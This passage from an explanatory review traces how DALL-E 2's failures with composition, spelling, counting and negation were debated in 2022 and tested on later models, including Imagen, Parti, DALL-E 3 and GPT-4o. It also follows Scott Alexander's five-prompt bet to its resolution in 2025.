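Conwell and Ullman found some sign that CLIP does respond to relations. They used a public version of CLIP to score how well each of their DALL-E 2 images matched its prompt, and compared the scores with people's judgments. The correlation across the 75 prompts was moderate, at 0.39. Some of that correlation may come from familiar combinations of objects, which both CLIP and people could rate highly.

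One commenter suggested that Gwern might be wrong to blame the compression of the text, and that the part of DALL-E 2 that makes the image might have its own trouble with composition. The comment was about a statue that a reader had requested. DALL-E 2 did well with the prompt "A bronze statue of three wise monkeys". A second prompt, "See no evil, hear no evil, speak no evil, statue of monkeys", was meant to produce the same group, in which one monkey covers its eyes, one its ears and one its mouth. The commenter observed that DALL-E 2 seemed to have learned that there should be three monkeys with their hands somewhere on their heads, but not that each should have them in a different place.

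This is a fair objection to blaming the text encoder alone, because the prompt names a standard image and hardly needs careful parsing. It is a weaker objection to blaming unCLIP as a whole, because the image embedding might record "monkeys with hands on heads" and lose the differences between them, just as it seemed to lose the colours of the cubes. Better tests would have been to encode a photograph of the real statue and decode it again, or to run the prompt through GLIDE.

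In preliminary trials, Rassin and colleagues found that the much smaller DALL-E mini didn't draw both meanings of an ambiguous word, and that Stable Diffusion drew both less often than DALL-E 2. They suspected that these two models only looked better because they followed prompts less faithfully. If so, the flaw had grown as models became more capable, and making them even larger would not obviously remove it.

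### Were faces and anime OpenAI's choice?

Gwern was right about the faces of real people. OpenAI said it had used "advanced techniques" to prevent photorealistic images of them, including public figures. This explains the altered lead actor in the *Firefly* pictures. It doesn't explain the distorted faces in crowds, which OpenAI had no reason to want. The 64-pixel first picture is a better explanation for those.

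Some readers suspected that the safeguards had damaged other pictures too. One had seen monstrous faces in a picture of a penguin jazz band in the style of Edward Hopper's *Nighthawks*, and wondered whether the system had treated the penguins as people. Swimmer963 generated pictures of penguins playing poker, with and without the Hopper style, and neither set had especially bad faces. Close-up details were a little worse in the Hopper set, as they generally were in crowded scenes.

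The case for a deliberate limit on anime is weaker. Gwern inferred from the pictures that OpenAI had left anime out of the training data, and thought that CLIP recognised characters such as Kyubey but the other models didn't. The unCLIP paper makes this mismatch plausible. OpenAI trained its CLIP image encoder on about 650 million images from two collections, but trained the prior, decoder and upsamplers on only one of them, which had about 250 million. CLIP could therefore have learned to recognise characters that were missing from the decoder's training data.

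It is unclear whether OpenAI left anime out on purpose. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company removed violent and sexual images from the training data. A strict filter might also have removed a lot of harmless anime, but that is a guess. Gwern's broader point holds either way, because a gap in one company's data isn't a limit of image generators. Gwern noted that other organisations' models already drew anime without trouble.

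### The critics' interpretation

Soon after DALL-E 2 launched, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted that "AGI is gonna be wild". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do. Marcus and colleagues thought it reasonable to doubt that DALL-E 2 was progress toward the common sense, comprehension and reliability that AGI would need.

Two of their captions were meant to test common sense. One described a man standing in the shadow of a maple tree in New England in January. DALL-E 2 correctly drew the tree without leaves but never put the man in the shadow. The other was "An old man is talking to his parents", and none of the ten images showed an old man with two people older than him. DALL-E 2 could have drawn the bare maple by imitating photographs of New England in winter. Pictures of an old man with his parents are rarer, and a model with few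 examples to imitate has to infer how old the parents must be.

Conwell and Ullman granted that DALL-E 2 could combine things it had probably never encountered together, as in a cartoon of a baby radish in a tutu walking a poodle. But they argued that compositionality also requires rules that bind things together, such as the relation "on", and that these rules have to work whatever the objects are. By this standard, DALL-E 2's success with the spoon in a cup didn't count as understanding, because it failed with the cup on a spoon.

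Conwell and Ullman's inference about DALL-E 2 is convincing, but a limit on image generators in general is harder to infer. They were careful to write that such models did not "yet" have relational compositionality. Gwern's explanation predicts the same failures, because a system that loses word order while turning a prompt into a picture will also fall back on familiar arrangements. More tests of DALL-E 2 probably could not have decided between the two views.

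In *Horse rides astronaut*, Marcus took the argument further in 2022, after Google announced its own image generator, Imagen. In the published examples, Imagen could draw an astronaut riding a horse but failed every time it was given "a horse riding an astronaut". A Google scientist then showed that it could draw this second scene if the prompt was worded in just the right way. Marcus concluded that the failure had to be in the connection between language and images, since the image part was evidently able to draw the scene.

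Marcus and Gwern both thought that the systems drew well but handled language badly. Gwern's remedy was a better text encoder, of a kind that already existed. Marcus thought the systems lacked a way to derive the meaning of a whole sentence from its parts and syntax, which nobody yet knew how to build. Systems like DALL-E 2 and Imagen treated a prompt as a string of words and had no step that worked out its grammatical structure. He therefore saw no reason to expect Imagen, the newer model, to avoid DALL-E 2's problems. But he had no access to Imagen, and acknowledged that his analysis relied on examples Google had chosen to share and might be wrong.

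The argument has a gap, because a network with no separate step for grammar can still learn to respond to grammar if doing so helps enough in training. Whether it helps enough when the training data is ordinary text and pictures is an empirical question, and in the spring of 2022 there was little evidence about it for image generators.

The two sides made different predictions about the next models. Gwern expected better text encoders, more data and larger models to fix both writing and complex scenes, without a new kind of architecture. Swimmer963 guessed that "just scaling it up some" would eventually solve spelling. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had also predicted quick fixes. His reason, given in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, was that newer versions of GPT had soon corrected most of the errors on Marcus's earlier lists.

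Marcus conceded that a right answer had become more likely for any given example, but he expected the underlying problem to remain. On that view, image models would keep failing to depict unusual relations when given sensible prompts, even if a persistent user could find a wording that worked. Conwell and Ullman did not predict whether larger models would do better, but they suggested changes to the architecture, such as the separate spatial pathway that some robotics systems use alongside CLIP, or layers that can multiply signals together, as some circuits in the brain appear to do.

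## Did later image models fix the failures?

Google announced two image generators soon after Swimmer963's survey, Imagen in May 2022 and Parti in June. Neither used unCLIP. Imagen had the kind of text encoder Gwern recommended, and Parti came in four sizes, so together they were an early test of both of Gwern's remedies.

### Imagen and Parti

Imagen is a diffusion model that builds up each image through the same three sizes as DALL-E 2. It differs mainly in how it handles the prompt. Google replaced CLIP with the 4.6-billion-parameter encoder of T5-XXL, a language model trained only on text. The encoder produces an embedding for each piece of the prompt, and the image model can use all of them at every step, so a long description doesn't have to fit into one CLIP embedding.

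In *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) compared Imagen with DALL-E 2 on DrawBench, their own set of 200 prompts in 11 categories. Some of the prompts came from Marcus and colleagues, including the pizza-sized quarter. Raters saw eight random images from each model and chose the set that fitted the prompt better. They clearly preferred Imagen in seven categories, and some of the largest margins were for colours, positions and writing. Both models struggled with conflicting scenes, such as a horse riding an astronaut.

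The two systems differ in too many ways for this to identify the cause. A second trial came closer. Saharia and colleagues trained two image models of one billion parameters each, one with T5-XXL and one with CLIP as its text encoder, and raters thought the T5-XXL version matched the prompts better in all 11 categories. On ordinary photo captions the two encoders had scored about the same, so CLIP's weakness only became visible with harder prompts. T5-XXL was also much larger than CLIP's text encoder, and the trial can't separate the effect of its size from the effect of learning from plain text. Size did matter, because larger versions of T5 gave better results than smaller ones. Enlarging the text encoder also helped more than enlarging the image model from 300 million to 2 billion parameters. (The measure of prompt matching in that last comparison was CLIP's own score, which is an awkward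 judge of CLIP's weaknesses.)

Gwern had wanted to see what GLIDE could do without unCLIP. OpenAI gave Google some GLIDE samples, and Saharia and colleagues found GLIDE considerably better than DALL-E 2 at putting colours on the right objects. This supports Gwern's claim that unCLIP had made binding worse. But Imagen was much better than GLIDE at rendering text, so dropping unCLIP alone would probably not have fixed the spelling.

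Parti is a better test of scaling alone. It represents a picture as 1,024 image tokens and predicts them one after another, as a language model predicts words. In *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained versions with 350 million, 750 million, 3 billion and 20 billion parameters on the same data, and had people compare the two largest on about 1,600 prompts. On 62.7% of the prompts, most raters thought the 20-billion version matched the text better. Writing was one of the areas where it improved most. It could put "Very Deep Learning" on a road sign at the edge of the Grand Canyon, while the 3-billion version's lettering was less accurate.

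The paper's comparison with DALL-E 2 is less useful because it uses FID, a statistical measure of how closely a batch of generated images resembles real ones, which doesn't show whether the right character has the red hair. The paper reports an FID of 7.23 for Parti and 10.39 for DALL-E 2, where lower is better.

The 20-billion-parameter version of Parti still had many of the problems in Swimmer963's survey. Colours spread to neighbouring objects, two animals in one prompt took on each other's details, and the model usually placed objects on the left or right at random. A request for a plate with no bananas could produce bananas. Parti could reliably draw up to seven objects of one kind, but the eight top-ranked images for "ten red apples" contained between six and 11 apples, and prompts with two different counts failed almost completely. To get a horse on top of an astronaut, Yu and colleagues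 had to avoid the word "riding" and ask for a horse sitting on the astronaut's shoulders, and most of those images still had errors.

They also recalled WordsEye, a 2001 program that used rules to parse a sentence and then arranged 3D models to match. It could handle counting, negation and position precisely, though its pictures were far worse than Parti's in every other way. Marcus had said that the new systems lacked a step like WordsEye's parsing. The 2022 results therefore supported Gwern on spelling, and to some extent on binding, but Marcus still had a good deal of evidence for his view.

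### A bet on five prompts

In June 2022 Scott Alexander bet $100 on the question with Vitor, a reader of his blog. Vitor thought DALL-E 2 failed because it had no internal model of the world, and that truly solving this might be as hard as building human-level AI. They agreed to test the best image model available on 1 June 2025, as chosen by Alexander, with five prompts:

- a woman in a library, in stained glass, with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth
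- an oil painting of a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat
- a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail, as digital art
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space, holding a fox that wears lipstick
- a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball in his hands, as pixel art

The model would produce ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if at least three of the prompts had at least one image that was correct in every detail, and Gwern would judge if the two bettors disagreed. Allowing ten images per prompt made the bet easier for Alexander to win. A model that drew a given scene correctly only 7% of the time would have about an even chance of getting it right at least once in ten independent tries.

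DALL-E 2 failed all five. In its pictures for the fourth prompt, the astronaut tended to wear the lipstick.

Three months later, Alexander declared victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* on Astral Codex Ten. Google had let him run the prompts on its unreleased models. By his count, Stable Diffusion got none of the prompts right, Parti got two (and a third in its 11th image, one past the limit), and Imagen got three: the cat, the llama and the basketball. Imagen did not generate people, so the images showed robots instead. Alexander pointed out that Google had announced Imagen before he made the bet.

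Many readers thought Alexander had judged the pictures too generously. Surge AI, a company that supplies AI developers with human ratings, asked ten of its raters to judge them. Nine accepted the best cat picture. They split evenly on the best llama, which had something like a globe on its rump where the bell should have been. None thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer or was standing inside a cathedral, and most of the balls were closer to orange than red. When 20 raters compared Imagen with DALL-E 2 on the same prompts, they preferred Imagen on three and DALL-E 2 on two. Alexander withdrew his claim to have won the bet and let it continue.

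Forecasters expected Scott Alexander to win his bet soon. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) asked whether a model would satisfy Edwin Chen, the head of Surge AI, by the end of 2023. The community's prediction was 90%, but the answer was no.

*DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (Chen, 2024) reported the trial that decided the bet, in which five raters judged each image. DALL-E 3, OpenAI's newer model, passed on two prompts, with nine good cat images out of ten and two good farmer images. None of its llamas had a bell near the tail, and none of its ravens had a key. Two of its astronaut images came close. In one, the fox wore lipstick but seemed to be floating beside the astronaut. In the other, the astronaut was holding the fox, but people who described the picture without knowing the prompt saw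 a cherry or a tongue at the fox's mouth instead of lipstick. Midjourney, a popular competitor, got none of its 50 images right.

### How much better was DALL-E 3?

The bet's prompts are too few to measure progress, but two groups of psychologists tested DALL-E 3 more thoroughly. One group, Conwell, Tawiah-Quashie and Ullman (2024), note in *Relations, Negations, and Numbers* that OpenAI credited much of the improvement to training on more detailed and accurate machine-written captions. GPT-4 also normally rewrites a prompt before DALL-E 3 draws it. Neither change is scaling in the plain sense. For their main tests, both groups told the system not to rewrite their prompts.

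*Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (Fu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reused Conwell and Ullman's 2022 prompts, with a third of them reworded because OpenAI's filters flagged words such as "kicking". People judged ten images per prompt. DALL-E 3 did better than DALL-E 2 on every relation. For "on", "in" and "near", average agreement between image and prompt rose from less than 0.4 to above 0.8.

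Next, Fu and colleagues took 30 prompts and swapped the two objects, so that a tiger chasing a rabbit became a rabbit chasing a tiger. Agreement fell significantly overall, with little change for "near" and "touching", where the swap doesn't change the meaning, and large drops for "on", "in" and "chasing". DALL-E 2 showed the same weakness with a spoon in a cup and a cup on a spoon.

Fu and colleagues suspected that the reversed scenes were rare in the training data. They had GPT-3 estimate how likely each sentence was and found that more likely sentences tended to get better pictures. The correlation was only 0.09, so GPT-3's estimate explains almost none of the variation. Conwell and colleagues found a stronger correlation, 0.43, when they looked up how often parts of their prompts occurred in Google Books. Familiarity probably still helped DALL-E 3, but neither measure counts what was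 in its training data.

A third set of 60 prompts described three things and two relations, as in "a spoon tied to a box, with the box near a cylinder". Scores were low for most combinations. Some decline is to be expected, because a model that gets each relation right 70% of the time, independently, will get both right only 49% of the time. The low scores therefore don't prove that combining relations was a separate difficulty.

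Conwell and colleagues wrote 35 new prompts about physical relations between everyday objects, such as a potato under a spoon. On average, raters accepted 45% of the images, compared with 16.9% for DALL-E 2 on similar prompts. "Under" and "tied to" had among the lowest acceptance rates. The group used 178 raters across all its experiments, which also covered negation and numbers.

When prompts asked for "something that is not a potato", or made the same request about a sheep or a snail, DALL-E 3 mostly drew the thing it was supposed to avoid. People accepted 12.3% of the images, and 40.7% when GPT-4 rewrote the prompts first. The easy solution is to replace the potato with something else, such as an apple, and about 13% of the rewritten prompts did this. Most still named the potato and suggested other objects as well, and DALL-E 3 often drew all of them together.

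Counting was hardly better than in 2022. People accepted about 75% of the images when the prompt asked for one object and about 9% when it asked for six, with a sharp drop at four. DALL-E 2 had also been fairly reliable up to three. Parti's figure of seven looks better, but a second model picked the best of 16 images, and Yu and colleagues gave no acceptance rates.

The last experiment in Conwell and colleagues' paper tested a remedy closer to Marcus's ideas. GPT-4 drew up a layout with a labelled box for each object, and a version of Stable Diffusion then filled in the boxes. People accepted only 29.4% of these images, against 45% for DALL-E 3 on the same prompts. For "covering", the rates were 14.3% and 54%, partly because flat boxes can't represent a blanket hiding a potato. Stable Diffusion may also have been the weaker image generator, so the result doesn't count against explicit structure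 in general. But it does show that adding a structured step won't automatically help, even when a good language model plans the layout.

### How the bet ended

By the end of 2024, Google's Imagen 3 was good enough, or nearly good enough, to win the bet. In *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3*, a LessWrong user gave it four out of five after generating only four images per prompt, with only the raven wrong. Alexander later gave three out of five to a set of Imagen 3 pictures from that December.

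On 1 June 2025 a reader ran the prompts on GPT-4o, the OpenAI model then available in ChatGPT. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports that GPT-4o got all five right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and was willing to call the basketball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Alexander conceded that the judges had been right to reject the earlier models, which he now thought had got some scenes right by coincidence.

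Alexander then tried a harder prompt, asking for a fox in lipstick with a red basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a specific headline, and a raven on its shoulder with a key in its mouth. GPT-4o couldn't quite do it. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, and expected the problem to go away when models could draw part of a picture, check the prompt and continue. He admitted that he couldn't prove this.

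Marcus replied the next day in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*. He accepted that Alexander had won the bet but denied that AI had mastered compositionality. He had asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row. He also suspected that the bet's prompts, public for three years, could have ended up in the training data. However, GPT-4o correctly drew a nightclub scene with a red basketball resting on a scientist's blue frisbee, and Marcus called the model markedly better than DALL-E 2. He predicted that failures like those with the stage scene would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

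Contamination could explain some of the success on the five prompts, but it is less likely to explain progress on obscure ones. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025) repeated a set of requests for things like a rabbit with four ears. In November 2024, ChatGPT had failed to draw 11 of them correctly in three tries. In July 2025, GPT-4o failed on only four of those 11, and on one new request. Its mistakes were also mostly closer to what was requested. Marcus used requests for odd body parts to criticize GPT-4o, so the model was improving even where he found it weakest.

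### The models of 2026

Spelling is the clearest case of a failure that went away. In a note added to *Scaling Image Generation Will Work* in 2023, Gwern wrote that the field now largely agreed that text in images was a matter of scale and that tokens made it harder. Anime had also become routine. In a second note, from mid-2026, he wrote that Google's Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 can write large amounts of accurate text, and that the old problems are mostly forgotten. Gwern is judging his own prediction, but anyone who uses these models can check his judgment.

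Gwern thinks both models are autoregressive, meaning that they predict a picture piece by piece, as Parti did. If so, the more successful design was the one the first DALL-E had used in 2021, rather than DALL-E 2's.

In April 2026, Willison (2026) shared an image from ChatGPT Images 2.0 that includes the scene Marcus made famous, a horse riding an astronaut. The astronaut rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle with a police car behind it. The model also added, unprompted, a legible road sign reading "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS". The astronaut has strangely long toes. One picture selected for posting can't establish a success rate, but it shows that the model could produce the reversed arrangement in a much busier scene than the one Imagen failed to produce.

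Measuring the rest has become harder, because older benchmarks no longer separate good models from very good ones. One is GenEval, an automated test of things like counting, position and colour. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for making image generators follow prompts more closely, describes GenEval as substantially saturated. Its automatic grader has also become unreliable. It rejected 227 of the images made with the new method, but when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 regraded those images, it marked 190 correct. If GPT-5.5 was right, about five in six rejections were mistakes. Other researchers have built a successor, GenEval 2, to deal with this.

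OpenAI has also developed newer models since Gwern's note. *GenOlympiad* (October 2026), a benchmark for frontier image models, cites a model called GPT-Image-2.5. The table below compares the 2022 failures with the evidence on later models. Published results may well exist for entries marked "Not checked."

| Failure of DALL-E 2 in 2022 | DALL-E 3 | Models of 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Traits on the wrong character | Passed two of the bet's five prompts (Chen) | GPT-4o passed all five in 2025 (Astral Codex Ten) but failed on five odd characters (Marcus); 2026 scores not checked |
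| Objects in the wrong relation | 45% of images accepted (Conwell and colleagues); worse when the objects were swapped (Fu and colleagues) | One good picture of a horse riding an astronaut in 2026 (Willison); scores not checked |
| Garbled writing | Not checked | Large amounts of accurate text by mid-2026 (*Scaling Image Generation Will Work*) |
| Counting | About 75% accepted for one object, 9% for six (Conwell and colleagues) | Not checked |
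| Negation | 12.3% accepted, or 40.7% with rewritten prompts (Conwell and colleagues) | Not checked |
| Anime | Routine for image generators by late 2023 (*Scaling Image Generation Will Work*) | Not checked |
| Faces in crowds, and hands | Not checked | Not checked |
| Unfamiliar objects, such as the Otto bicycle | Not checked | Not checked |
| Editing one part of a picture | Not checked | Not checked |
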